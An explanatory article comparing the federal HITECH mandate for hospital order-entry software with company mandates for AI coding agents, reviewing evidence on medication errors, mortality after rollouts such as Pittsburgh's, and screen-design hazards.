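# Mandated adoption of workplace automation and its safety consequences: clinical software and AI coding agents

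## What have hospitals and software companies been required to use?

An automation mandate is a top-down requirement to use a technology at work, backed by money, a penalty, a deadline, a target or the threat of losing a job. Congress imposed a large one on US hospitals in 2009, through a law that first paid them to replace paper charts with software and later cut the income of those that had not. In the mid-2020s, software companies began to mandate AI tools that write code. A quota is a mandate expressed as a number, such as the share of orders entered electronically or the share of engineers using AI each week.

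In both hospitals and software companies, several people handle a piece of work before it can hurt anyone, and the new tools changed what each person does.

### A drug order, from doctor to bedside

When hospitals kept paper charts, a doctor treating pneumonia wrote down the name of an antibiotic, a pharmacist deciphered it and a nurse gave the dose. Today the doctor types the drug, dose and timing into the patient's electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds the chart and that staff use to order, document and look up care. Entering orders this way is called computerized provider order entry (CPOE). The pharmacist no longer has to read handwriting, and the software can compare the order with the rest of the chart, such as a recorded penicillin allergy.

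If a doctor orders amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, an alert appears before the order is final. The federal certification standard in CMS's *Stage 3 Objectives and Measures, Objective 3 of 8* (2017) required warnings about drug-drug and drug-allergy conflicts to appear before anyone completed the order and acted on it. (CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, runs the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans.) The doctor can change the drug or override the alert and continue. An override may be right or wrong, since the "allergy" may turn out to be an upset stomach from childhood. A stricter alert, the hard stop, blocks the order until someone else agrees or a condition is met. Too many alerts cause alert fatigue, in which a clinician begins to override or ignore further warnings without attending to them, according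 to *Clinical Decision Support*, a guide from ONC, the federal office for health software.

A pharmacist then reviews the order and sends the drug to the ward. In barcode medication administration, a nurse at the bedside scans the patient's wristband and the drug package. The software checks both codes against the order, warns the nurse if they don't match, and logs the dose.

These checks catch different mistakes. The scan stops a drug from going to the wrong patient, but it cannot catch a bad choice by the doctor, because the package matches the order. The allergy alert depends on the allergy list. If nobody entered a patient's penicillin allergy, no alert appears when the doctor orders amoxicillin, and the scan accepts the drug because it matches the order.

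A mistake anywhere along this path is a medication error. An injury from a medicine is an adverse drug event. Most of the safety research concerns adverse drug events caused by medication errors. A usability hazard is a feature of a screen or workflow that makes a harmful mistake more likely, such as two similar patient names side by side in a list. A workaround is an informal way of getting the job done that departs from the procedure the software assumes.

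### A code change, from AI agent to live use

An engineer at an online shop, for example, might want to let customers correct their address after paying. She describes the task to an AI coding agent, a system that completes software tasks with limited supervision by writing and changing code and running commands. The agent reads the existing code, edits several files, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail. Suppliers measure and bill this work in tokens, which are small units of text.

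The agent or the engineer then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes submitted for checking. Automated tests run on it, and in code review another engineer, an automated tool or both examine it. The human reviewer can ask for changes or approve, and an approval without written comments is called a silent approval. Someone then merges the change into the shared code and releases it to customers, often to a small fraction of them first. Unlike a nurse who has given a dose, the engineers can usually undo the change by restoring the old version if orders start going to the wrong houses.

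The tests have the same weakness as the wristband scan. An agent that misunderstood the task may write both the code and its tests, and the code will then pass despite being wrong. Order entry also leaves the choice of drug to the doctor, whereas a coding agent writes the change itself, so the human's role is increasingly limited to describing the task and checking the result.

### The HITECH Act and "meaningful use"

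American doctors and hospitals had been slow to buy this software. The law professor Nicolas Terry writes in *Certification and Meaningful Use* that by 2009, 17% of doctors and 10% of hospitals had even a basic EHR, and 13% of hospitals had order entry. President George W. Bush had promised in 2004 that all Americans would have electronic records within ten years, but he left the funding to the market. Terry blames mismatched incentives. Hospitals paid for the software while insurers got much of the savings, and exchangeable records were worth little to the first hospital that had them.

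The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH) became law on February 17, 2009, according to *Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records*. It offered incentive payments to doctors and hospitals that made "meaningful use" of certified software, a term CMS had to define. Terry puts the money for these payments at about $27 billion.

The amounts are in CMS's *Standards for the Electronic Health Record Technology Incentive Program* (2015). A physician who started in 2011 or 2012 could receive up to $18,000 in the first year, then $12,000, $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000. That makes $44,000, which happens to be the going estimate in 2005 of what an EHR cost per physician to buy (running it cost another $8,500 a year). For a hospital with *n* discharges a year, where *n* lay between 1,150 and 23,000, the calculation began with

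$2,000,000 + $200 × (*n* − 1,149).

CMS multiplied this amount by Medicare's share of the hospital's work, and then by a factor that fell from 1 to ¾, ½ and ¼ over four years. A hospital with 10,000 discharges and a Medicare share of one half would get about $1.9 million in the first year and $4.7 million in total over the four years. If it waited until 2015 to start, it would get about $1.4 million in total.

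Medicare then began cutting payments to those that did not comply, starting with hospitals in October 2014 and physicians in January 2015. The regulation reduced a non-complying physician's Medicare fees by 1% in 2015, 2% in 2016 and 3% in 2017, with exemptions for hardship such as a lack of internet access. The cut normally depended on the physician's record two years earlier, so the 2015 cut was normally based on 2013.

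CMS raised the bar in stages. These were the hospital requirements that bear most directly on drug safety:

| Requirement | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | Over 30% of patients on any medicine have at least one order entered electronically (alternatively, over 30% of orders) | Over 60% of orders | Over 60% of orders |
| Laboratory orders | None | Over 30% | Over 60% |
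| Imaging orders | None | Over 30% | Over 60% |
| Decision support | One rule | Five interventions | Five interventions |
| Drug-drug and drug-allergy checks | On for the whole reporting period | On for the whole reporting period | On for the whole reporting period |
| Electronic tracking from order to bedside | None | Every dose, for over 10% of medication orders | None |

The first two columns come from the same regulation, and the Stage 3 order-entry figures come from CMS's *Stage 3 Objectives and Measures, Objective 4 of 8* (2017). "Decision support" means software that gives staff relevant information when they make a decision. A documentation template or a standard set of orders for a condition could qualify as one of the five interventions, which did not have to be pop-up alerts. Interaction warnings did not count towards the five, so hospitals had to run those as well.

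The Stage 3 requirements in the last column never took effect for most hospitals. CMS's *Overview of the OPPS/ASC Final Rule Changes for the EHR Incentive Programs* (2016) announced that the order-entry and decision-support measures would be dropped starting in 2017 for hospitals reporting to CMS. The Stage 3 thresholds then applied only to hospitals reporting solely through Medicaid, the program for poorer patients. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Meaningful Use Changes in 2017 OPPS Final Rule* (2016) reports that the measures had "topped out", meaning that scores were already high.

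About 9% of general hospitals had a basic record system with electronic medication orders in 2008, and 44% did in 2012, according to *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*. The 2012 figure was 62% among large hospitals and 38% among small ones. By the end of 2015, 84% of non-federal acute-care hospitals had an EHR that included order entry, according to a government figure cited in *Trends in the use of computerized physician order entry*. Adoption rose after the payments, but the timing alone does not show that the payments caused the increase.

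The Medicare half of the mandate continues as the Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program, while the Medicaid half ended on December 31, 2021 (CMS, 2026). According to CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Guide for Eligible Hospitals* (2026), a hospital must score at least 80 points, with no zero on any measure, or lose three quarters of its annual Medicare payment increase. It must also attest that it has assessed itself against eight federal guides on EHR safety, which the Stage 1 and Stage 2 rules did not require.

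England launched a national program in 2002 to equip its public hospitals with centrally purchased record systems, and the government announced in 2011 that it would dismantle the program. Germany has required doctors to fill in a national electronic patient file since October 2025.

### Four forms of compulsion

HITECH combined four kinds of pressure that are worth keeping apart, because a company can apply any one of them alone.

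*Payment* rewards use. In the clinical case, this was the federal payment of $44,000 per physician. Software companies tend to link pay to use less directly. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in an April 2025 memo that their performance reviews would include questions about AI use. This link is much looser than a federal payment because a review is only one factor in pay.

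A *quota* sets how much a tool must be used. Stage 2 set the threshold at more than 60% of medication orders. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote in September 2025 that AI was generating about 40% of the company's daily code and that he wanted more than 50% by October.

Some requirements came with a deadline. Physicians new to the federal program had to attest by October 1, 2014 to avoid the 2015 fee cut. Engineers at Coinbase had less time. Armstrong said in an August 2025 podcast interview that he had told them to get set up with AI coding tools by the end of the week.

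A *sanction* is a penalty for not using the required software. For physicians, it was the fee cut, which started at 1%. Armstrong said in the same interview that he had fired some of the engineers who missed the deadline without a good reason.

CMS penalized hospitals and practices, and hospital managers then had to decide how much to pressure doctors and nurses. Coinbase penalized individual engineers directly.

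### Goodhart's law

Any quota is subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A number is useful at first because it rises and falls with something people care about. Once pay or a job depends on the number, people look for the easiest way to raise it, and they may do so without improving what they care about.

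A hospital could pass the patient-based version of the Stage 1 order-entry test while entering few of its medication orders electronically. If it had 1,000 patients on medicines, with ten medication orders each, it would pass if 301 of them had a single electronic order, which is 3% of all its medication orders. Stage 2 closed that gap by counting orders instead of patients. But CMS's *Modified Stage 2 Objectives and Measures for 2017, Objective 3 of 9* (2016) allowed a nurse or certified medical assistant to enter an order that the doctor had given aloud, as long as this made the first record of it. In that case, the allergy alert appears to the nurse or assistant rather than to the doctor who chose the drug.

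Other measures were similarly loose. Stage 1 required that more than 80% of patients have at least one entry on the allergy list, or a note that they had no known allergies. A patient with three drug allergies counted toward that share even if only one was recorded. Hospitals had to keep the interaction checks on, but they would still have complied if their doctors overrode every alert. AI quotas are at least as loose. An engineer can count as a weekly user after asking a chatbot one trivial question, and an agent that redoes the same task five times uses five times the tokens.

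None of this proves that hospitals gamed the thresholds or that the thresholds did harm. Some targets work well enough despite Goodhart's law, particularly when the easiest way to meet them is to do what they were meant to encourage. Entering most orders electronically may well have been easier than running paper and software side by side. But at every stage, the order-entry thresholds measured only use. A hospital could meet them whether its orders were safe or dangerous, so finding out whether patients came to less harm required separate measurements.

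## Did required clinical software make patients safer?

Early measurements of order entry were encouraging. In 1999 the physician David Bates and his colleagues reported on three medical units that had moved from handwritten orders to software. They counted medication errors, excluding missed doses, for several weeks before the change and again in three later years as the hospital added features such as warnings about allergies and drug interactions. The error rate fell by 81%, from 142 to 26.6 per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient spending one day in the hospital).

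The rate fell unevenly. It dropped to 51.2 in the first period after the change, then rose to 74.0 in the second, mostly because of one screen for ordering potassium chloride. It reached its lowest point after the hospital revised that screen.

Most medication errors hurt nobody, so 81% fewer errors does not mean 81% fewer injuries. Adverse drug events on these units, including unpreventable ones, fell from 25 to 18, or from 14.7 to 9.6 per 1,000 patient-days. *Using information technology to reduce rates of medication errors in hospitals* reports that errors that led to an injury fell from 2.9 to 1.1 per 1,000 patient-days once the hospital had added more decision support. The units had about 1,700 patient-days in the first period and 1,900 in the last, so the number of these injuries fell from roughly five to two, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

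An earlier evaluation, *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, found that near misses, meaning dangerous errors that nobody caught but that happened to do no harm, fell by 84%. Preventable injuries fell by only 17%, from 4.69 to 3.88 per 1,000 patient-days, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.37). The software made orders legible and complete, but it had relatively little decision support, so a legible order could still be for a drug that the patient should not have.

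*The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled six studies and found about half as many preventable drug injuries with order entry as with paper (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Medication errors also fell by about half across 16 studies. But 13 of the 16 compared a hospital before and after the change, a design that can't separate the software's effect from other improvements made in the meantime, such as better staffing or a new pharmacist on the ward. The analysis also excluded studies of children, the source of the most alarming result.

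### Three children's hospitals, one vendor

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched to computerized order entry across the whole hospital over six days in October 2002. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether the switch had saved lives among children transferred from other hospitals, and found that their death rate had risen. In the 13 months before the switch, 39 of 1,394 transferred children died (2.80%), compared with 36 of 548 (6.57%) in the five months after. At the old rate, about 15 of those 548 children would have died. After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before the switch (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

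Seattle Children's Hospital began using computerized order entry the following year. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared mortality in the hospital's intensive care unit in the 13 months before and after the change. Mortality was 4.22% before and 3.46% after. Among transferred children, it was 9.6% before and 6.29% after. Neither difference was statistically significant.

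Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford introduced computerized physician order entry (CPOE) in November 2007. InformationWeek's *Research Correlates CPOE With Reduced Deaths* reports that the hospital's adjusted mortality fell by 20%, which the researchers estimated could mean 36 fewer deaths over 18 months.

All three hospitals bought their software from Cerner, as Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) confirms. Seattle had the same order-entry system as Pittsburgh. Stanford also started with Cerner's core product, but its team customized it heavily, according to Christopher Longhurst, the physician who oversaw Stanford's clinical software and led its mortality study. A difference between vendors therefore cannot explain why deaths rose at only one of the three hospitals.

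| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went live | October 2002 | 2003 | November 2007 |
| Patients studied | Children transferred from other hospitals | Children in intensive care | All inpatients except obstetric ones |
| Months compared | 13 before, 5 after | 13 before, 13 after | 82 before, 18 after |
| Unadjusted mortality | 2.80%, then 6.57% | 4.22%, then 3.46% | 1.01%, then 0.72% (monthly average) |
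| Order sets | No working sets for these patients | Standardized sets | About 300 sets |
| Urgent drugs | Orders had to go through the software | Staff kept a route outside the software | Orders for the sickest premature babies stayed on paper for six months |

In Pittsburgh, the software seems to have delayed treatment for children who needed it urgently. Before the switch, staff wrote orders while a child was still on the way so that the drugs would be ready. Afterward, they could not enter orders until the child had arrived and someone had registered the admission. Joseph Carcillo, one of the study's authors, described further delays in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). An order that once took seconds to write could take 10 to 20 clicks. If the child then got worse, the doctor could not add orders while the pharmacist was working on the first one. Nurses, who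 had been able to take drugs straight from a dispensing cabinet near the bed, now had to wait for the order to pass through the system.

The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) reports that a nurse also had to activate each order and the pharmacy had to process it before the drug arrived. The computers sometimes froze. The new routine also drew doctors and nurses away from the bedside, where they might have noticed a child deteriorating.

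Order sets, which let a doctor enter all the standard orders for a condition at once, could have saved some of this time, but Pittsburgh had none that worked when its software went live.

Leaders from the two hospitals met before Seattle's launch to work out what had gone wrong, according to a summary of the study by Del Beccaro and colleagues. Seattle then prepared standardized order sets, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the software, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Stanford prepared for longer. Today's Hospitalist's *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (2010) reports 18 months of planning, followed by tests in which staff ran the software alongside the paper process with real patients. Staff found that they could not register critically ill premature babies fast enough, so they kept those babies' orders on paper for the first six months.

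The speed of the switch probably mattered less than the preparation. Stanford also switched all at once, in what Today's Hospitalist calls a "big-bang" launch, and deaths fell. Pittsburgh's managers wanted theirs to be among the first American children's hospitals to enter 100% of orders electronically. The hospital set this quota for itself seven years before HITECH. The quota left little room for exceptions, and Carcillo thought the hospital would have refused to allow any.

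### Objections to the three studies

Cerner disputed the Pittsburgh result. James Fackler, its director of critical care, pointed out in *UPI picks up on pitfalls of bad clinical computing* (2005) that deaths in children's intensive care are highly seasonal. The five months after the switch ran from October to March, while the 13 months before it included every season. The objection is reasonable, but the researchers had already compared the five months after the switch with the same calendar months before it, and the association with higher mortality remained.

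A harder problem is that the hospital changed much more than its software. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) lists the other changes: the ban on ordering before patients arrived, a move from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, more distance between doctors and nurses, and new roles for staff. Any of these might have caused deaths even without electronic order entry. Han and colleagues themselves wrote that their design could not establish cause and effect. But the hospital made several of these changes to run the software, so the objection is a better defense of the software than of the rollout.

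A second account of the same rollout, *The introduction of computerized physician order entry and change management* (Upperman, Staley and Friend, 2005), reported it as a success, and another analysis from the hospital found fewer adverse drug events afterward. Both accounts can be true. Most children on a ward are at some risk from a wrong dose and can safely wait a few minutes for the right one, but a child who arrives in shock may be at greater risk from the wait. Carcillo similarly thought the software worked well for ordinary patients and poorly for those who needed many drugs at once.

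The Seattle study has the opposite weakness, since it could have missed a real increase in deaths. Only 284 of its 2,533 patients came from other hospitals. At the reported death rates, fewer than 30 of them died, so the comparison with Pittsburgh's patients rests on few deaths. A repeat analysis using Pittsburgh's time window, 13 months before the software and five after, also found no rise. But the two studies covered different groups of children. Seattle counted only those in intensive care, while Pittsburgh included transferred children on every ward. Before the software, Seattle's transferred patients were already dying at more than three times Pittsburgh's rate. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) collected comments from seven specialists on the two papers and concluded that the papers were "almost non-comparable".

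The cause of Stanford's 20% fall in mortality is also hard to identify. Around the same time, the hospital adjusted its intensive-care staffing, created rapid response teams for patients who suddenly deteriorate and started a residency program for new nurses. Longhurst replied that only the response teams and order entry coincided with a significant change in mortality in eight years of data. Even so, the confidence interval for the fall ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the true effect could be close to zero.

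Stanford saw no significant change in harm from medicines, which was already rare there. Longhurst suspected that fewer children died because order entry sped up treatment, with urgent drugs, scans and laboratory results all arriving sooner after a doctor ordered them. Speed could also explain the opposite result at Pittsburgh, where order entry slowed urgent treatment and more children died. This explanation is still a guess based on two hospitals.

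Two studies of other intensive care units found no significant increase in mortality. Keene, Ashton and colleagues (2007), in *Mortality before and after initiation of a computerized physician order entry system*, looked for an increase like the one in Pittsburgh among newborns and children at Montefiore Medical Center in New York. In the year's worth of data before order entry, 29 of 917 patients died (3.16%), compared with 9 of 374 (2.41%) in the first six months after it. The study had about an 82% chance of detecting such an increase. Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system*, followed adults in a Riyadh intensive care unit and found no significant change in mortality after one, three or twelve months. That unit had spent a year preparing order sets and then provided round-the-clock technical help for the first two weeks.

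Pittsburgh therefore looks like an exception among the intensive care units that researchers have studied. It may not be so rare among all hospitals, because a hospital whose launch goes badly has little reason to publish the results. In *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality"*, Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) praised the Pittsburgh team for its courage and wrote that setbacks and failures of this kind were "all too common". In 2010, when the federal payments were about to start, Longhurst said they rewarded hospitals for introducing order entry "faster, rather than properly".

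### Results from thousands of hospitals

Larger studies can average out the peculiarities of any one launch. *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time To Mature* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018) used national data from 2008 to 2013, a period that includes the first HITECH payments. The study covered 3,249 hospitals and measured 30-day mortality for 15 common conditions among patients aged 65 or over, according to UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018).

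Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether a hospital had an EHR or not. Lin and colleagues counted the separate functions of a basic EHR, because hospitals usually add these one at a time. They estimated three things:

- In 2008, mortality was 0.11 percentage points higher for each function that a hospital already had.
- Each of those functions then went with a fall of 0.09 points a year as it matured.
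- Each function that a hospital added during the study went with a fall of 0.21 points a year.

Take a hospital that had five functions in 2008. Its mortality would be 5 × 0.11 = 0.55 points higher than that of a comparable hospital with none, or between five and six extra deaths per 1,000 patients. This gap would then shrink by 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 points a year. The time needed to close it is

0.11 / 0.09 ≈ 1.2 years,

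and the answer is the same for any number of functions, since both figures grow in proportion.

The 0.11 comes from comparing different hospitals in a single year. It does not measure the effect of going live, so it is not evidence that hospitals need time to recover from it. The researchers explain in Physician's Weekly that the baseline was the number of functions a hospital had in 2008, and that some hospitals may have had theirs for many years by then. Large and teaching hospitals were particularly likely to have started early. They also tend to attract sicker patients, and billing data measure only roughly how sick a patient is. Some or all of the 0.11 may therefore reflect sicker patients rather than the software.

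The study's third estimate is its best evidence on what happens after a hospital adopts clinical software, and it points toward lower mortality. However, the estimate uses annual data, which could hide a bad few months at the beginning. It also doesn't prove that the software caused the improvement. The gains came mainly from hospitals with fewer than 399 beds and from those without teaching programs. The researchers suggested that in such places a new record system may have been a large, visible project that prompted wider efforts to improve care. If so, those efforts account for some of the improvement.

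Death rates also miss most mistakes, because most mistakes do not kill. Freedman, Lin and Prince studied preventable complications after surgery in a national sample of hospital stays from 2003 to 2010. Order entry reduced these complications by 11% among patients with few other illnesses and by 17% among those with common diagnoses, but made no detectable difference for complicated cases. The researchers think this is because decision support works best where clear guidelines exist. They found no change in complications that depend on a surgeon's skill or on a physical accident, which order entry should not affect.

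Pennsylvania has required hospitals to report safety events, from near misses to deaths, since 2004. *Saving Patient Ryan*, by Hydari, Telang and Marella, used these reports to compare hospitals that had adopted "advanced" records, meaning order entry or electronic notes by doctors, with hospitals that had not yet done so. An early version, with data up to 2012, estimated that reported events fell by 27% after adoption. The published version, with data up to 2014, lowered the estimate to 17.5%. It attributes the decline to fewer medication errors, patient falls and complications, and also finds a drop in events of medium and high severity.

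Reports may have fallen because staff busy with new software filed fewer of them. In the early version, reports of skin injuries such as pressure sores barely changed. Order entry does little to prevent these injuries, so a drop in reports of them would have suggested that staff were reporting less of everything. This is only partial evidence, because a nurse might still report a pressure sore, which is plain to see on the patient, and not report a late dose. That version also estimated an 8% fall in deaths, but the estimate was far too imprecise to distinguish from no effect (P = 0.42).

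### Early harm and later gains

Software projects often go badly at first and pay off later, and people often cite this pattern to defend a difficult launch. The clinical evidence for later benefits is stronger than the evidence for early problems.

Several results suggest that gains take time. Freedman and colleagues found that complications began to fall a year after hospitals adopted order entry, and stayed lower. In the Bates study, the error rate was lowest in the final period, after years of added features and repairs. Lin and colleagues found larger benefits as functions matured. Hydari and colleagues counted a hospital as an adopter only from the year after its software went live, partly because a new system may take months to stabilize. Their estimate therefore does not measure the software's effect in those first months.

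The best direct test of early harm is *Adverse inpatient outcomes during the transition to a new electronic health record system* (Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena, 2016). It matched 17 American hospitals that went live with a new record system in 2011 or 2012 with 399 others in the same regions. Some of the 17 were replacing one electronic system with another. The study compared the 90 days before the switch with the 90 days after it, and left out hospitals that had spread the change over more than a day, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

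Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the comparison hospitals from the change at the hospitals that switched. For instance, if mortality rose by 0.4 points at the hospitals that switched and by 0.3 points at their neighbors, the estimated effect of the new software would be only 0.1 points. The subtraction removes the effect of a bad flu season that hits every hospital in the region, so it addresses the kind of objection Cerner had raised about Pittsburgh.

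Healthcare Dive reports raw mortality of 6.74% before the switch and 7.15% after it. After accounting for the other hospitals, Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in deaths, readmissions or safety events. A sudden switch therefore does not normally cause a large rise in deaths among older patients. The study cannot rule out a small rise, and an average over 17 hospitals could hide a disaster at one of them. It also does not cover children, because it used Medicare data.

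Few other studies of such switches are as broad. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a research review, found 15 publications that measured clinical care, and 12 of them came from single sites or small health systems.

Pittsburgh is thus the main evidence for an early dip in safety. Longhurst said that the whole increase in deaths there came in the first three months, and that the hospital later reversed it. Early harm seems to be something a poor rollout can cause rather than a stage every hospital has to pass through. If so, a rise in deaths after a launch is a reason for managers to stop and look for the cause rather than wait for the system to mature, which would have been a terrible response in Pittsburgh.

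Electronic records probably do reduce mortality in the long run, but only modestly. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) compared the two years before and after adoption at 708 hospitals between 2000 and 2007, and found that 30-day mortality was about 0.18 percentage points lower after adoption. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital and primary healthcare settings* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 54 studies published up to 2022. Over half found no significant effect on mortality, and most of the rest found a reduction (20 studies according to the abstract, 23 according to the main text). The two that found an increase were the Pittsburgh study and a randomized trial of alerts for kidney injury.

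Combining 42 of the studies gave an odds ratio for death of 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.99. At that ratio, if 5% of patients died with paper records, about 4.7% would die with electronic ones, or three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. This estimate is rough because the studies' results differed considerably, only four of the 54 were randomized trials, and some tested a particular alert rather than the move from paper to software. A small effect on deaths is compatible with a halving of preventable drug injuries, since most people who die in hospital die of the illness that brought them there.

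## How did screen design cause medication errors?

New software can halve a hospital's medication errors and still introduce kinds of errors that did not occur on paper. Many of these start with a usability hazard, and the user may be acting reasonably.

Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 20 or 30 mg, but the pharmacy stocks only 10 mg tablets for convenience, and the order screen lists the drug in 10 mg units. A junior doctor who has never prescribed the drug assumes 10 mg is the normal dose and orders it. Her order is legible and complete, and an overdose check won't flag it because the dose is low. The barcode scan won't catch the error either, though a pharmacist might. If no one does, the patient gets half of what he needs, or less.

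Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) reported that junior doctors at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania ordered drugs this way. Their paper, *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, identified 22 ways the hospital's order-entry software made medication errors more likely.

### Twenty-two hazards in one system

Ross Koppel, a sociologist, began the study by asking junior doctors about stress and the causes of prescribing errors, and they brought up order entry. The team then held 32 individual interviews with junior and senior doctors, nurses, and pharmacy and technology managers, as well as five focus groups. They also followed doctors and nurses at work and watched pharmacists review orders. They then wrote a survey based on what they had heard, and 261 junior doctors completed it, or 88% of those who regularly ordered drugs through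 the system.

Koppel and colleagues sorted the hazards into two classes. The ten in the first class arose because the hospital scattered information across systems that did not share it. The misleading 10 mg display is in this class because it showed the pharmacy's stock where doctors expected medical guidance. In the survey, 73% of the junior doctors had used the display within the past three months to find a low dose of an unfamiliar drug.

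Lapsed antibiotics were another error of this kind. The hospital generally approved an antibiotic for three days, after which a doctor had to renew it. On the second day, a reminder sticker went onto the patient's paper chart. But doctors now ordered drugs from the electronic chart, which showed no reminder, so they missed the sticker and the treatment stopped. The next doctor could not tell whether a colleague had stopped the drug on purpose, and some of these gaps continued indefinitely. Within three months, 83% of the junior doctors had seen a gap caused by a late renewal, and about 40% saw one at least a few times a week.

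The other twelve hazards came from software rules that did not fit the way people worked. When a patient went into surgery, the software canceled all his existing drug orders. The surgeon ordered new drugs, but the software held the orders until a nurse in the recovery area activated them. A doctor then had to log in again and reactivate each one, which surgical residents said they sometimes forgot to do. If nobody had logged the patient out of recovery, the software suspended his orders even when the doctor could see him in a bed on the ward.

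The paper's abstract overstates how often doctors met these hazards. It states that three quarters of the doctors had observed each hazard, indicating that the hazards occurred at least weekly. The survey covered only ten of the 22 hazards, and the detailed results list eight survey items. The share of doctors who reported a problem at least a few times a week ranged from 22%, for delays in canceling a drug, to 55%, for trouble specifying a drug or ordering one outside the hospital's standard list. These figures are still high for a hospital that had used the software since 1997.

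### An old system at a single hospital

The software industry objected immediately. *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* (Chin, 2005) reports that the system dated from the late 1960s, that its vendor, Eclipsys, had stopped selling it in the late 1990s, and that the hospital had replaced it by the time the study came out. David Classen, a physician at a consulting firm, called it "an embryonic early version" of order entry. Many other hospitals were still using it, however. Koppel accepted that newer systems had fewer of these faults, but he had watched them produce new ones.

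David Bates, whose own research had found the 81% fall in medication errors, made the more serious objection that the study had not measured whether order entry raised or lowered the error rate. Koppel and colleagues had acknowledged this, writing that many of the same errors had existed on paper and that their survey covered risky situations rather than injuries. Pharmacists also reviewed every order and rejected about 4% of them. The 22 hazards are problems to repair, but they don't show whether the hospital would have been safer with paper, so they are compatible with the 81% fall Bates found.

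Bates also thought the researchers blamed the software for too much. In *Study: CPOE can increase risk of medication errors*, he attributed the frequent downtime to the hospital's underlying computer system. Robert Wears, an emergency physician who co-wrote an editorial on the research, thought bad programming was only part of the problem, because designers had assumed that doctors would choose orders in a quiet room with plenty of time. The distinction matters mainly for deciding who should fix each problem. A vendor can enlarge the type on a crowded patient list, but moving the antibiotic reminder off the paper chart requires the hospital's departments to cooperate.

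Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020) found similar hazards a decade later in very different software. For *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, they interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists who prescribed drugs at a large English hospital. The hospital had built its own system, with checks for dose ranges, allergies and interactions. Eighteen of the 23 mentioned picking the wrong item from a drop-down list, such as the drug just above or below the intended one. The software also suggested a drug after the first few letters, which made it easy to accept the wrong one.

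The software's default values caused a subtler problem. One senior doctor described a patient who took 10 mg of baclofen, a muscle relaxant, once a day. The patient had trouble swallowing, so the staff changed the tablets to a liquid. The software then filled in its standard dose for the liquid, 5 mg three times a day, which raised the daily total by half without anyone deciding to raise it. A doctor making the same change on paper has to write out the dose again, which gives them at least one chance to think about it.

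Alshahrani and colleagues interviewed only people who volunteered, so the 18 out of 23 figure can't be used to estimate how often prescribers choose the wrong item. The interviews do show that the problem also occurred in software developed after the 1960s.

### The potassium chloride screen

*The Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry on Medication Error Prevention* (Bates, Teich and colleagues, 1999), the study behind the 81% fall, provides the best measurement of the effect one bad screen can have. The screen was for potassium chloride, which treats a shortage of potassium but can stop the heart if a patient gets too much.

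| | 1992 (before order entry) | 1993 | 1995 | 1997 (revised screen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication errors, excluding missed doses | 242 | 134 | 132 | 50 |
| Potassium chloride dose errors | Not reported | 77 | 101 | 0 |
| All other errors | Not reported | 57 | 31 | 50 |
| Intercepted potential adverse drug events per 1,000 patient-days | 15.8 | 31.3 | 59.4 | 0.5 |

An intercepted potential adverse drug event is an order that could have injured the patient if someone had not caught it. The rate of these events nearly quadrupled between 1992 and 1995, while the hospital was adding safety features to the software. In 1995, potassium chloride accounted for 101 of the 132 medication errors. After the hospital revised the screen, the potassium chloride errors disappeared, and intercepted events fell from 106 to one.

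Kaushal and Bates (2001), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)*, blame the structure of the screen and call the fault "easily rectified", yet it was present in both 1993 and 1995. One reason may be that the error was easy to tolerate because staff caught it before it hurt anyone. Bates and colleagues noted that someone intercepted it every time, usually a nurse according to Berger and Kichak (2004) in *Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The fault might have lasted longer if researchers had not been counting the errors.

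Berger and Kichak used the same data to argue that order entry can injure patients in its early years. Preventable injuries rose from 5 in 1992 to 15 in 1993, which they called a 200% increase. But the 1993 count covered more patient-days, so the rate only about doubled, from 2.9 to 5.7 per 1,000 patient-days. They conceded that the numbers were too small for statistical significance. The potassium screen cannot explain the rise, because none of the bad potassium orders reached a patient.

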